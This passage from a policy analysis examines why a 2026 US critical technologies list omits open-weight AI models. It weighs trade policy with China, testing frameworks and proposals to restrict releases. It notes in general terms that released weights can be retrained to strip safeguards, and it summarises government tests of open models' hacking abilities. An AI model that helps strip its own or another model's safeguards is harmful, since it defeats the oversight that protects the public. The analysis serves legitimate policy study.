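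This weakens the comparison with Huawei, at least on the cost of removal. The chairs reply that a model is in some ways worse than a radio on a tower, because people can adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products until nobody knows where it came from. That makes Chinese models hard to remove, but it gives Beijing power over their users only if the models themselves behave badly, for example through hidden flaws, which is a separate security question.

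Leverage over future models is more plausible. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, so users keep needing new ones. The chairs point to new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and to reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. War on the Rocks adds that Chinese law obliges the country's developers to assist state intelligence work, even when their models are free.

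The same rapid turnover also limits this leverage. In about a year, the most-liked models on Hugging Face went from mostly Meta's Llama family to an international mix led by China's DeepSeek-R1. If Meta couldn't hold on to its users, Alibaba may not either. American developers also have an opening, so the position looks less permanent than talk of a global foundation implies.

Beijing seems to value open release as a way to gain influence abroad. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has issued a directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also says that researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap technology exports with close ties that keep users dependent on Chinese technology.

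Schiffer's supporters can take the directive as a sign that Beijing sees open models as a way to spread its technology. The House chairs see a plan to create dependence. Their case would be stronger if Beijing limited foreign access to new models, though such limits would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

Influence over standards is the vaguest part of the argument. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which attracts more users. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* treats open models as a source of soft power for both countries. Neither idea explains exactly how a popular model would let China set a standard that others must follow.

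According to Hugging Face's report, most open models are still tuned for Nvidia's chips, but Chinese developers increasingly release theirs with support for Chinese chips as well. A foreign data center that has standardized on such models would find it easier to buy Chinese hardware. This would matter a good deal to an American strategy that relies on the country's lead in chips, though the report gives no evidence that foreign buyers are switching yet.

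Schiffer also leaves out countries that build their own models. South Korea named five national champions to do this in 2025, and three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once in February 2026. Switzerland also has a public program. According to Hugging Face, models tend to be used most in the region where they were made. Some countries that avoid American closed models may therefore use local models instead of Chinese ones.

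### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models trail closed ones by months, rather than the years that could have justified leaving them out of the strategy. In testimony to Congress in April, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimate compares countries, but it is a fair rough guide to the gap between open and closed models because most Chinese developers publish their weights and most top American models are closed.

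The House chairs think that even a six-month gap is now too optimistic an assumption in areas such as cybersecurity. Their example is the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In September an American developer reported that this model could build complete software attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. The example is alarming because of what the model can do and because no developer can withdraw it now that it has been released. But five months is not much less than six, so the example doesn't show that the gap has closed.

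The importance of a five-to-seven-month lag depends on the job. It hardly matters for summarizing support calls, and Airbnb's experience fits Schiffer's view that developers will spread whatever is good enough and cheap. But the lag could be decisive in a contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks. A strategy aimed mainly at military advantage might reasonably put the most capable models first, which are American and closed. Schiffer and Tucker would presumably answer that the country needs both open and closed models, which is also Brookings' position.

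### What a mention on the list could change

Even if this argument is right, a few words in an appendix might not lead companies to release more models. Meta and Nvidia released new open models in the weeks before the strategy came out, although no version of the list had ever mentioned open weights. They had commercial reasons to do so. Rai describes the releases as a response to competition for developers, and Nvidia also sells AI chips.

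American open-model developers mainly lack money and computing power. Brookings notes that investment in open-weight companies is far smaller than in OpenAI and Anthropic. The House committees found that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want, while leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidized computing. The chairs' proposals for federal computing time and government purchases address both shortages, and the White House could adopt them without changing the list.

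An entry might still have reassured American companies deciding whether to publish expensive models, since in August 2026 they didn't know whether Washington would restrict open releases. But the list is an awkward place for that reassurance, because the strategy around it also aims to keep critical technologies away from adversaries, and publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone. Developers who saw "open-weight models" on the list might have wondered whether OSTP meant to promote them or control them.

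## The case that the omission decides nothing

Tucker's complaint assumes that someone at OSTP decided to leave open-weight AI out. The opposing view is that the list never needed an entry for open weights, so the lack of one is not evidence of any policy. The list's wording gives this view some support, and the administration's actions on open models before and after August 2026 give it more.

### How OSTP describes its own list

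In the introduction to Appendix A, the White House writes that each area's subfields "illustrate its scope but are not meant to be comprehensive". A technology can therefore belong to an area without being listed under it. Machine translation, for instance, has no entry of its own, but it would be odd to conclude that the White House had abandoned it.

OSTP also refers to whole areas when it instructs agencies to include in their research "a dedicated focus on maintaining U.S. leadership in identified CET areas". An agency could justify funding work on an open-weight model by citing AI and autonomy, even without a matching subfield on the list.

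The caveat isn't enough to make the whole argument, though. If it made every missing subfield meaningless, OSTP's removal of batteries and data centers would be meaningless too, and few people would accept that. But somebody had to decide to strike out the 2024 entry for data centers. Open-weight AI was never on the list, so it could be missing in 2026 without anyone having thought about it. Still, outsiders can't rule out that an agency proposed an entry and lost the argument.

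A drafter with room for 12 examples of AI subfields picks the ones that seem most worth naming, and OSTP chose agent identification, which no earlier list included. Open-weight models plainly fall within the AI area, but the caveat isn't evidence that OSTP considers them important.

### Whether open release is a technology at all

The "foundation models" entry covers both open and closed models. Defenders of the list could also argue that openness isn't a technology. Suppose a company finishes training a model on Monday, sells access to it through its own servers, and publishes the weights on Friday. The weights are the same on both days, and the only changes are who has a copy and on what terms. A list of technologies wouldn't normally mention that, just as an entry for drones wouldn't mention whether the maker sells or leases them.

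This is the best of the textual arguments, but it depends on the list being stricter than it is. Some entries name a use or a quality, so it is worth checking whether any comes close to naming a method of release.

"Distributed and privacy-preserving machine learning" describes how a model is trained, not how it is released. Each hospital in a group, for example, can train a copy of the model on its own records and send back only the resulting changes to the weights. Engineers have to write a different training program to do this. A developer can make a closed model open just by publishing a file, but can't make an ordinary model's training private by changing how the model is released.

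"Hardened operating systems for consumer use" comes closer. "Hardened" is a technical quality, meaning that attackers have fewer ways in, but "for consumer use" identifies the customer. A hardened system for consumers could share most of its code with one for soldiers, yet OSTP specified the market, presumably because it wants ordinary people's devices to be harder to attack. It could also have specified who should get a model. "Cost-effective on-demand and reusable space launch" likewise mentions price and availability, two of the main reasons people give for wanting open-weight models. "Digital assets" also fit awkwardly on a list of technologies, since a token is something people own and trade as much as a piece of technology.

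Even so, engineers have to design a cheap reusable rocket differently from an expensive disposable one. None of the 87 subfields is about licensing or the terms on which a maker provides its product. The argument holds up in this narrow form, because an entry for just "open-weight models" would have been the only one defined by such terms.

OSTP had no need to mention open weights, but it could have, because open release creates technical problems of its own. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it and strip out its safeguards, so some researchers try to build safeguards that survive retraining. Others compress published weights to fit small devices, or work out which original a modified model came from. An entry such as "security of openly released models" would have described real research and fit the list's style alongside "adversarial robustness and AI security".

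### The plans that OSTP promised

Near the end of the strategy, the White House says that OSTP and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's main forum for security policy, will coordinate more detailed strategies or plans for the technologies in Appendix A. These should explain how the country can advance the strategy in each field and "account for competitor moves and countermoves". Chinese developers' practice of publishing model weights is one of the clearest competitor moves in AI, so an AI plan that followed this instruction would almost have to address open-weight models.

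The Next Web describes the AI plan as one OSTP "still owes" and expects it to show whether the office left open weights out on purpose. But the strategy's commitment includes no deadline or promise of publication, and the phrase "strategies or plans" leaves it unclear whether every area will get its own. A document about rivals' countermoves might well be classified.

The plan also couldn't settle the question The Next Web wants it to settle. A mention of open weights would show what officials thought when they wrote the plan, possibly after reading Tucker's article, rather than what the list's drafters had in mind in August.

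General searches on federal AI policy on 6 December 2026 found no published AI plan from OSTP and the NSC. None of the searches targeted the plan itself, so they could have missed one released with little publicity. In early October the government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presented the July 2025 Action Plan as the administration's AI strategy, as one would expect if nothing had replaced it. OSTP has no deadline, so it isn't late after nearly 16 weeks without a plan.

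### What the Action Plan offered

With no plan to go on, the best evidence of the administration's view of open models is its record, which begins with the Action Plan. The Action Plan, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a whole section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI".

The administration gives three practical reasons there. Startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider. Many businesses and government bodies have sensitive data that they can't send to an outside company. Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to do rigorous experiments. The administration also sees "geostrategic value" in open models because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It concludes that the country should have leading open models "founded on American values".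 It leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer, but says the government "should create a supportive environment for open models".

Five recommended actions follow:

- Develop a financial market for computing power. Companies that need a lot of it often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers, which most academics and many startups can't afford. The idea is to create spot and forward markets like those for commodities, so that smaller buyers could get what they need when they need it.
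- Work with leading technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program of the National Science Foundation.
- Build a permanent operation to run that program.
- Publish a new national plan for AI research and development, with OSTP in the lead.
- Have the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

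These would help people who use or study open models, and cheaper computing power would help some who build them. But none of the five pays a company to train an open model or requires an agency to buy one, which makes the program fairly modest for something with geostrategic value.

OSTP, which drafted the 2026 list, was to lead the research plan and help with the computing market under this heading. It therefore knew that the administration had a policy on open models, so it is hard to believe that the subject never came up.

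A more plausible explanation is that whoever drafted the 2026 strategy may have thought of open models as a commercial and academic subject that the Action Plan had already dealt with. The Action Plan has three pillars, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, and its section on open models is in the innovation pillar. By contrast, OSTP says the 2026 strategy focuses on "military capabilities, homeland defense and resilience, and other direct intersections with national security".

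### The debate over Chinese models

By summer 2026, the debate in Washington had shifted from encouraging American open models to blocking Chinese ones, for instance through the Entity List, and to limiting what American developers could publish. The Next Web reported that American startups were fighting the proposed restrictions, while Anthropic was pressing for closer scrutiny of open-weight models.

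Anthropic didn't ask for a ban, however. Three days after Nvidia and its allies published their July letter in favor of open weights, the company wrote that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked instead for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". He also warned about authoritarian governments overtaking American AI and about the use of models in cyberattacks or biological attacks.

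The administration doesn't seem to have imposed a general ban on Chinese models either. In November, the chairs of two House committees were still recommending a ban for federal systems and contract work, which would have made little sense if one already existed.

The administration wanted American open models to spread and was considering how to keep Chinese ones out. An unqualified entry for "open-weight AI" would have covered both American models like Nvidia's Nemotron and Chinese ones like Alibaba's Qwen. Such an entry was still possible, since the list is about keeping American leadership in each field, but this overlap would have given a cautious drafter another reason to stop at "foundation models".

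### A testing framework with an exemption

The administration made its most concrete decision about open models two weeks before the strategy, in its framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities. Trump had ordered the framework on 2 June in Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design it.

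Agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government together choose which partners get it early, to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this section authorizes mandatory licensing or advance approval for the "publication, release, or distribution" of AI models.

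Under the order, a model qualifies because of what it can do, whether it is open or closed. Officials must therefore have introduced the distinction when they worked out the details over the following two months.

Two sources told Reuters on 4 August that officials had informed leading AI companies that the government wouldn't test open-weight models (*Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, 2026). The next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, added that it was for models made by US companies. That restriction probably changes little, because the program is voluntary and a Chinese developer would be unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the National Security Agency. But it fits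 the pattern of favoring open models if they are American.

Besides the wish for more American open models, Tech Brew suggested a practical reason for the unexplained exemption: a government review would be "pretty toothless" when anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. The exemption may also reflect that the program was designed for models that go first to the government, then to trusted partners, then to everyone else. A closed developer can widen access gradually and pause if something goes wrong, while an open developer can share a model privately at first but cannot pause once it has published the weights.

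OSTP's leadership should have known about this. The order required officials to consult the president's assistant for science and technology while designing the framework, and Kratsios, who holds that post, also directs OSTP. When the strategy came out on 17 August, the question of how to treat open-weight models had already reached him that summer. This counts against pure oversight as an explanation, but it doesn't point to hostility, since the reported result favored open models.

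### Cairncross in Las Vegas

On the day companies heard about the exemption, National Cyber Director Cairncross spoke on stage with the head of the startup Reflection AI at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. He said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth".

Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* called Cairncross's remarks one of his clearest public endorsements of open models. He described open source as a "vital" part of American AI because it helps startups and developers who might otherwise have no access to the most advanced systems. He argued that traditional regulation would stifle development and be out of date within 48 hours. Instead, he proposed a flexible arrangement in which the government and companies exchange information and respond quickly to problems.

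These remarks are hard to reconcile with a decision, 13 days later, that open-weight AI doesn't matter to national security. A senior security official had just said publicly that the administration wanted the whole world to use it. However, Cairncross spoke of "looking at ways" to build it up, which suggests that the administration didn't have a program yet.

### Reports of a change of course

The exemption may not have lasted long. On 13 August, nine days after the meeting with the companies, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the framework.

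The government could test open models without turning against them, since participation would still be voluntary under the June order and developers could still publish weights afterwards. But the talk of including them in testing suggests that the policy was unsettled in the week before the strategy came out. OSTP may have known that colleagues were still arguing about open models and kept the subject out of a document that would stand for years, which would make the omission neither an oversight nor a rejection. There is no direct evidence for this explanation. It fits the dates, although a 24-page strategy that several agencies had to read was probably close to final by early August.

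The public can't easily find out what happened next, because the framework is secret. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't released the version it finalized in August. Conner (2026) wrote in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear on 13 October which models the framework covers. Accounts of both the exemption and its possible reversal therefore depend on what unnamed people told reporters. Several outlets reported the exemption, so we can be fairly confident that officials announced it on 4 August, but we don't know whether it still applies.

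### From the September accord to December

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

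1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

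Mascellino's account includes no provision on open weights, whether to encourage or exempt them. As described, the commitments seem to apply to a frontier model however its developer releases it. This has some practical importance because Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI have all published open models. Monitoring a model "during training and deployment" is an odd fit for these models, since other people deploy them on their own computers.

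Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

According to Mascellino, the White House's executive order of the same day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino mentions no measure in it on open weights.

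DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported on 5 October that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was taking over the White House's AI portfolio. This puts an intelligence official in charge of a subject that the Action Plan had treated mainly as a matter of innovation. Clayton might be more wary of open models than Cairncross, or more interested in having American ones to compete with China's, and nothing Clayton has done so far shows which.

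In early December the administration was still working on the accord. Officials from its AI task force met the six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that outside auditors are due by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews in January. Whoever writes the standards will have to decide what monitoring means for an open-weight model that other people run.

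### Where a real priority would appear

Someone who shares Tucker's view could accept this whole record and still object. The 2026 strategy exists to support the National Security Strategy, so one would expect officials to list in it what they consider important for security. OSTP even quotes the National Security Strategy on wanting American technology and standards, especially in AI, to "drive the world forward". The Action Plan treated open models as a way to achieve this, whereas the 2026 strategy seeks to influence standards by cooperating with like-minded partners and taking part in international standards bodies. Open models would have been an obvious addition to that approach, but OSTP did not include them.

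The drafters also knew the Action Plan. Their pillar on resilience cites its proposed AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which the Department of Homeland Security would help owners of critical infrastructure exchange warnings about AI threats. They took this security measure from the Action Plan but not its section on open models. They also write that "focused prioritization is what makes the strategy affordable as well as effective", and by that standard whatever they left out was less of a priority.

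The counterargument is that the strategy omits much of the AI policy that the administration plainly cares about. It covers military and homeland defense, and its AI passages mostly concern autonomy, cybersecurity and the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence. It doesn't endorse closed models either. If omission meant low priority, the commercial AI services that Tucker thinks the White House favors would be a low priority too.

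That reply is weaker where OSTP discusses funding. OSTP says agencies should put research funds where they complement private investment, and pay more of the cost of security needs that companies have little incentive to meet. A drafter could have thought that companies such as Meta and Nvidia were already meeting the need for open models. But if the House committees were right that American companies couldn't match the Chinese models, open models are the kind of gap OSTP wants public money to fill, and would have been a good example to name.

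The objection about the testing exemption is harder to answer. Leaving a model out of a voluntary review saves its developer up to 30 days and some paperwork, but doesn't provide computing power, funding or customers. It may even hurt the developer, because those in the program get the government's assessment of their models and help choose early users, and a cautious buyer might prefer a model that the government has tested. Small developers were at a further disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview of the framework, while the big companies had read it. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

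There is little sign of a larger program of support. In November the House chairs, who belong to the president's party, were still asking for federal computing time and government purchases. Both would have been natural steps after the Action Plan, and the chairs evidently thought the president hadn't taken them, or hadn't taken them far enough.

The omission more likely reflects no decision at all than a decision against open models. If Tucker's reading is right, the administration downgraded open-weight AI in an appendix within two weeks of exempting it from testing and calling for its adoption worldwide, and then did nothing to follow up. There is much less evidence that the administration is committed to open models. Its officials have repeatedly praised them but done little to build them, and a drafter with no program to cite might easily have produced the list that OSTP published.

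OSTP could clear this up by explaining the omission. The searches on 6 December found no official explanation, though none of them was aimed at finding one. A published AI plan would be better evidence than the appendix. If the plan discussed China's open models among the "competitor moves" but not American ones, it would be much harder to call the silence an accident.

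## The case against making open-weight AI a security priority

OSTP may also have been right to leave open weights out, whatever its reason. A security strategy should promote technologies that help the United States more than its adversaries, and on this view publishing a powerful model's weights is a poor way to do that. The developer can't take the weights back, users can remove the safeguards, and China's army can download the model as easily as Britain's can. The most capable models are also now good enough at attacking computer systems to worry the governments that test them.

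A government can allow open-weight AI without making it a priority, so these arguments don't amount to a case for a ban. People who accept the premises want quite different policies.

### Who wants which restriction

Some people would put conditions on release only for the most capable models. The best-known version of this position is Dario Amodei's statement of 27 July on behalf of Anthropic. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he wants all "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed, to go through mandatory tests before release. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities.

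The statement doesn't say where the threshold should be or what should happen to a model that fails. An open-weight model that failed would presumably stay unpublished, so the proposal could stop some releases even though Anthropic opposes a ban on the category. Masnick (2026) scorns this distinction in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* and points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. The company does have a commercial interest here, as chipmakers do in free models. Testing closed models too would burden Anthropic itself, but open developers may find the same test harder to pass because they can't promise to monitor users afterwards.

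Some people who do not sell closed models hold similar views. *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper from February 2026, proposes tiers of release, in which a model's assessed risk determines how open it may be, rather than ideology or commercial pressure. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) would put Chinese models through the same mandatory safety testing as any others. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but says their developers should not be excused from reducing foreseeable risks.

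A different group worries about Chinese models in American systems. The House committee chairs would bar these models from federal systems and contract work, and in July some officials were reportedly considering a ban on their use by American companies. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Because this position is about where a model comes from, it gives no reason to leave American open models off a critical technologies list. The chairs want more American open models.

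The mildest position is that Washington should let developers publish weights but not help them pay for it. This fits the 2026 list best, but prominent advocates are hard to find. The closest argument appears in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which describes it in order to rebut it. The argument is that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because a company has less reason to spend heavily on training frontier models if a rival will soon give away something similar. *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that this misunderstands how markets create value, and it favors a mix of open and closed models.

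OpenAI and Google don't belong in any of these groups. Both sell mostly closed models, but they signed the July letter the weekend after it appeared, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) reported that Pichai, Google's chief executive, publicly endorsed the campaign. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) took this as opposition to a ban on Chinese models, although Brockman didn't say so directly.

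### Weights that nobody can recall

A government can get a closed model switched off, but not a model whose weights are already on thousands of private machines. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

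The episode also supports the opposing argument. Customers around the world lost a tool they had built on because one department sent a letter to one company. A hospital or foreign ministry running its own copy of an open-weight model would have been unaffected. Dependence on a few closed providers is also a risk, and the US government showed in June that it could cause an outage itself.

The permanence of an open-weight release is bad only to the extent that the model is dangerous. For a model that summarizes support calls, permanence is mostly an advantage. A capability threshold is therefore easier to defend than a rule for all open models.

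Because release is permanent, a developer who publishes a model too early can't undo it, while one who is too cautious can still publish next month. That is a good reason to test first, but a slow review could also lose a developer much of its audience, since interest in a new open model usually fades within weeks.

### Safeguards on someone else's computer

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, run separate software that checks what users ask for, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are included when a developer releases a model's weights. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that safeguards are often easy to remove.

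An open-weight model can help with cyberattacks even when nobody has removed its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. The model helped to develop attacks on software and carry out offensive cyber operations "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

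Supporters of open weights reply that outside scrutiny finds flaws. The signatories of the July letter think openness makes it easier to develop safeguards, and Brookings argues that open systems aren't inherently less secure than closed ones. Open-source software gives this reply some support, because many people can read the code, and when someone spots a flaw, users install the fix.

Only part of that process works for AI models. Outsiders can find a weakness in a model, and its developer can publish a better version, but anyone who wants to exploit the weakness can keep the old file. Scrutiny therefore helps users who want a safe model but does little to stop people who want an unsafe one. Amodei rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to build and would rather settle the question by testing. He also mentions research by Anthropic and a company called AE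 Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make open-weight models safer.

If such methods work, this premise gets much weaker, and the methods would be an obvious subject for a list of critical technologies. Hedlin accepts that open weights pose special safety problems and concludes that the United States should make safer ones a national priority, since otherwise other countries will build on Chinese models. This is a problem for anyone who cites safety to defend OSTP's silence, because if published weights are dangerous and permanent, there is some reason for a security strategy to mention them, if only as a research problem. The premises justify declining to promote open release unconditionally, but not ignoring it.

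### What rivals gain from an American release

Chinese laboratories get access to an American open-weight model on the same day as allied laboratories. This is hard to reconcile with the strategy's aim of protecting American technology.

The objection that open releases help Chinese developers is weak against the models American companies publish now, because the best American open-weight model trails several Chinese ones and offers those developers little they lack. The objection is much stronger against the models that supporters want the government to help build. If a federal program brought American open models up to the frontier, each release could give Chinese developers months of progress.

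American export rules haven't tried to deal with this. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of some closed models' weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that it excluded published weights, so a company could avoid the rule by publishing its weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) think Beijing supports open weights partly because the United States has no legal tools to regulate them once they are public.

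Amodei, the best-known advocate of testing open models, doesn't regard them as the main threat. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He writes that whether the models have open weights is "irrelevant" to that danger, and that the most dangerous model might be a secret one given only to the Chinese military and security services. He is discussing Chinese models there, not what China could learn from American ones.

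### What the 2026 evaluations found

In July, AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The tests included individual hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks. The open models were also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, and AISI warned that defenders would have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

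The joint test of Kimi K3 sounds more reassuring. It used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets toward turning each of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and was the best open-weight model on the test, but it was well behind the American models and couldn't manage the hardest levels.

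The two results are compatible. When closed models improve quickly, a model only five months behind can be much worse, yet it may match today's best in another five months. A lag in months indicates how long defenders have before an ability becomes available to everyone, while a difference in scores indicates the closed models' current advantage. The 15% performance gap in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* is a difference in scores, so it can't be compared with AISI's lag in months.

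These tests don't show how many attackers use open-weight models, or whether those attackers do more damage than they would with a closed model or ordinary hacking tools. A model that succeeds on a simulated network may also fail on a real one that people are monitoring. The models tested are all Chinese. The results are a fair guide to the abilities of models that attackers can download, but they are little help in estimating the extra risk from an American release that is weaker than what is already available.

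There is much less evidence on biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed experts with PhDs on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting experiments. Those results are for frontier models in general, and there seems to be no comparable public test from 2026 of the leading open-weight models. Open-weight models may not trail by the same few months in biology as in hacking, because a developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data and progress in one field needn't match progress in another. Someone with good written advice may also still lack the skill to make a pathogen in a laboratory.

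The claim that defenders need capable models too looks weakest in biology. It is persuasive in computer security, where a good model can find a flaw in time for the owner to fix it before anyone attacks. Hugging Face's staff also used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in after a closed one refused. In biology, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defense would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop Covid vaccines.

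The best evidence for restricting open-weight models is about hacking, but defenders benefit from the models too. The most frightening argument is that the models could help someone cause biological harm, though nobody seems to have published the relevant tests.

### What export controls and bans could reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something that users need and a government can still control. The weights file no longer qualifies because it is so easy to copy.

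Advanced chips are the obvious candidate. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling them to China and to crack down on smuggling, mainly to keep China from training more powerful models than the United States. He adds that this would indirectly reduce misuse, because fewer powerful models would appear beyond the reach of American law. But chip controls do little about models that already exist, and some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

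A ban would be harder to design than its supporters suggest. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what one would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, which is roughly a country's control over the technology it relies on. Much depends on whom the ban would bind:

- Federal agencies and contractors are the easiest, because the government can write the condition into its contracts.
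- Private companies are harder to check, as the hidden Chinese base of Cursor's main model showed.
- Download sites could remove a model, but copies would remain elsewhere.
- American developers could be forbidden to publish, which would act while somebody still controls the weights. It would also invite a lawsuit. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

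None of these measures would stop a criminal abroad. Amodei makes the same point about a ban on business use, arguing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The Atlantic Council prefers to "regulate conduct, not code", which would mean pursuing people who misuse the models instead of restricting the models. That works better against people within reach of American courts than against foreign intelligence services.

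R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only affects who can get it easily. Its test case is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April after the model found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox and old flaws in other widely used software.

Judging by the September report on Zhipu's open-weight model, holding Mythos back from general release gave software makers roughly five months. This time is useful if they spend it fixing the flaws Mythos found. The leading developers therefore have a reason not to publish their newest weights immediately, but a company already half a year behind has much less reason to withhold its own.

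### If Beijing closes the door first

The simplest reply to all these proposals is that Chinese companies will publish open-weight models anyway, as they did through the summer of 2026. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers had predicted a crackdown ever since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, "yet the open releases have kept coming". In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two.

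China showed signs of reconsidering open release even before the speech. Nine days earlier, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the companies' best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026). Cheung and Wang expected a tiered system in which basic models would be released freely, frontier models would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. This is close to what some American advocates of a capability threshold want.

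On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access to models over the internet. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights, and considers what it means for "AI sovereignty", many countries' hope of running AI on their own terms. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) was less alarmed, arguing that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

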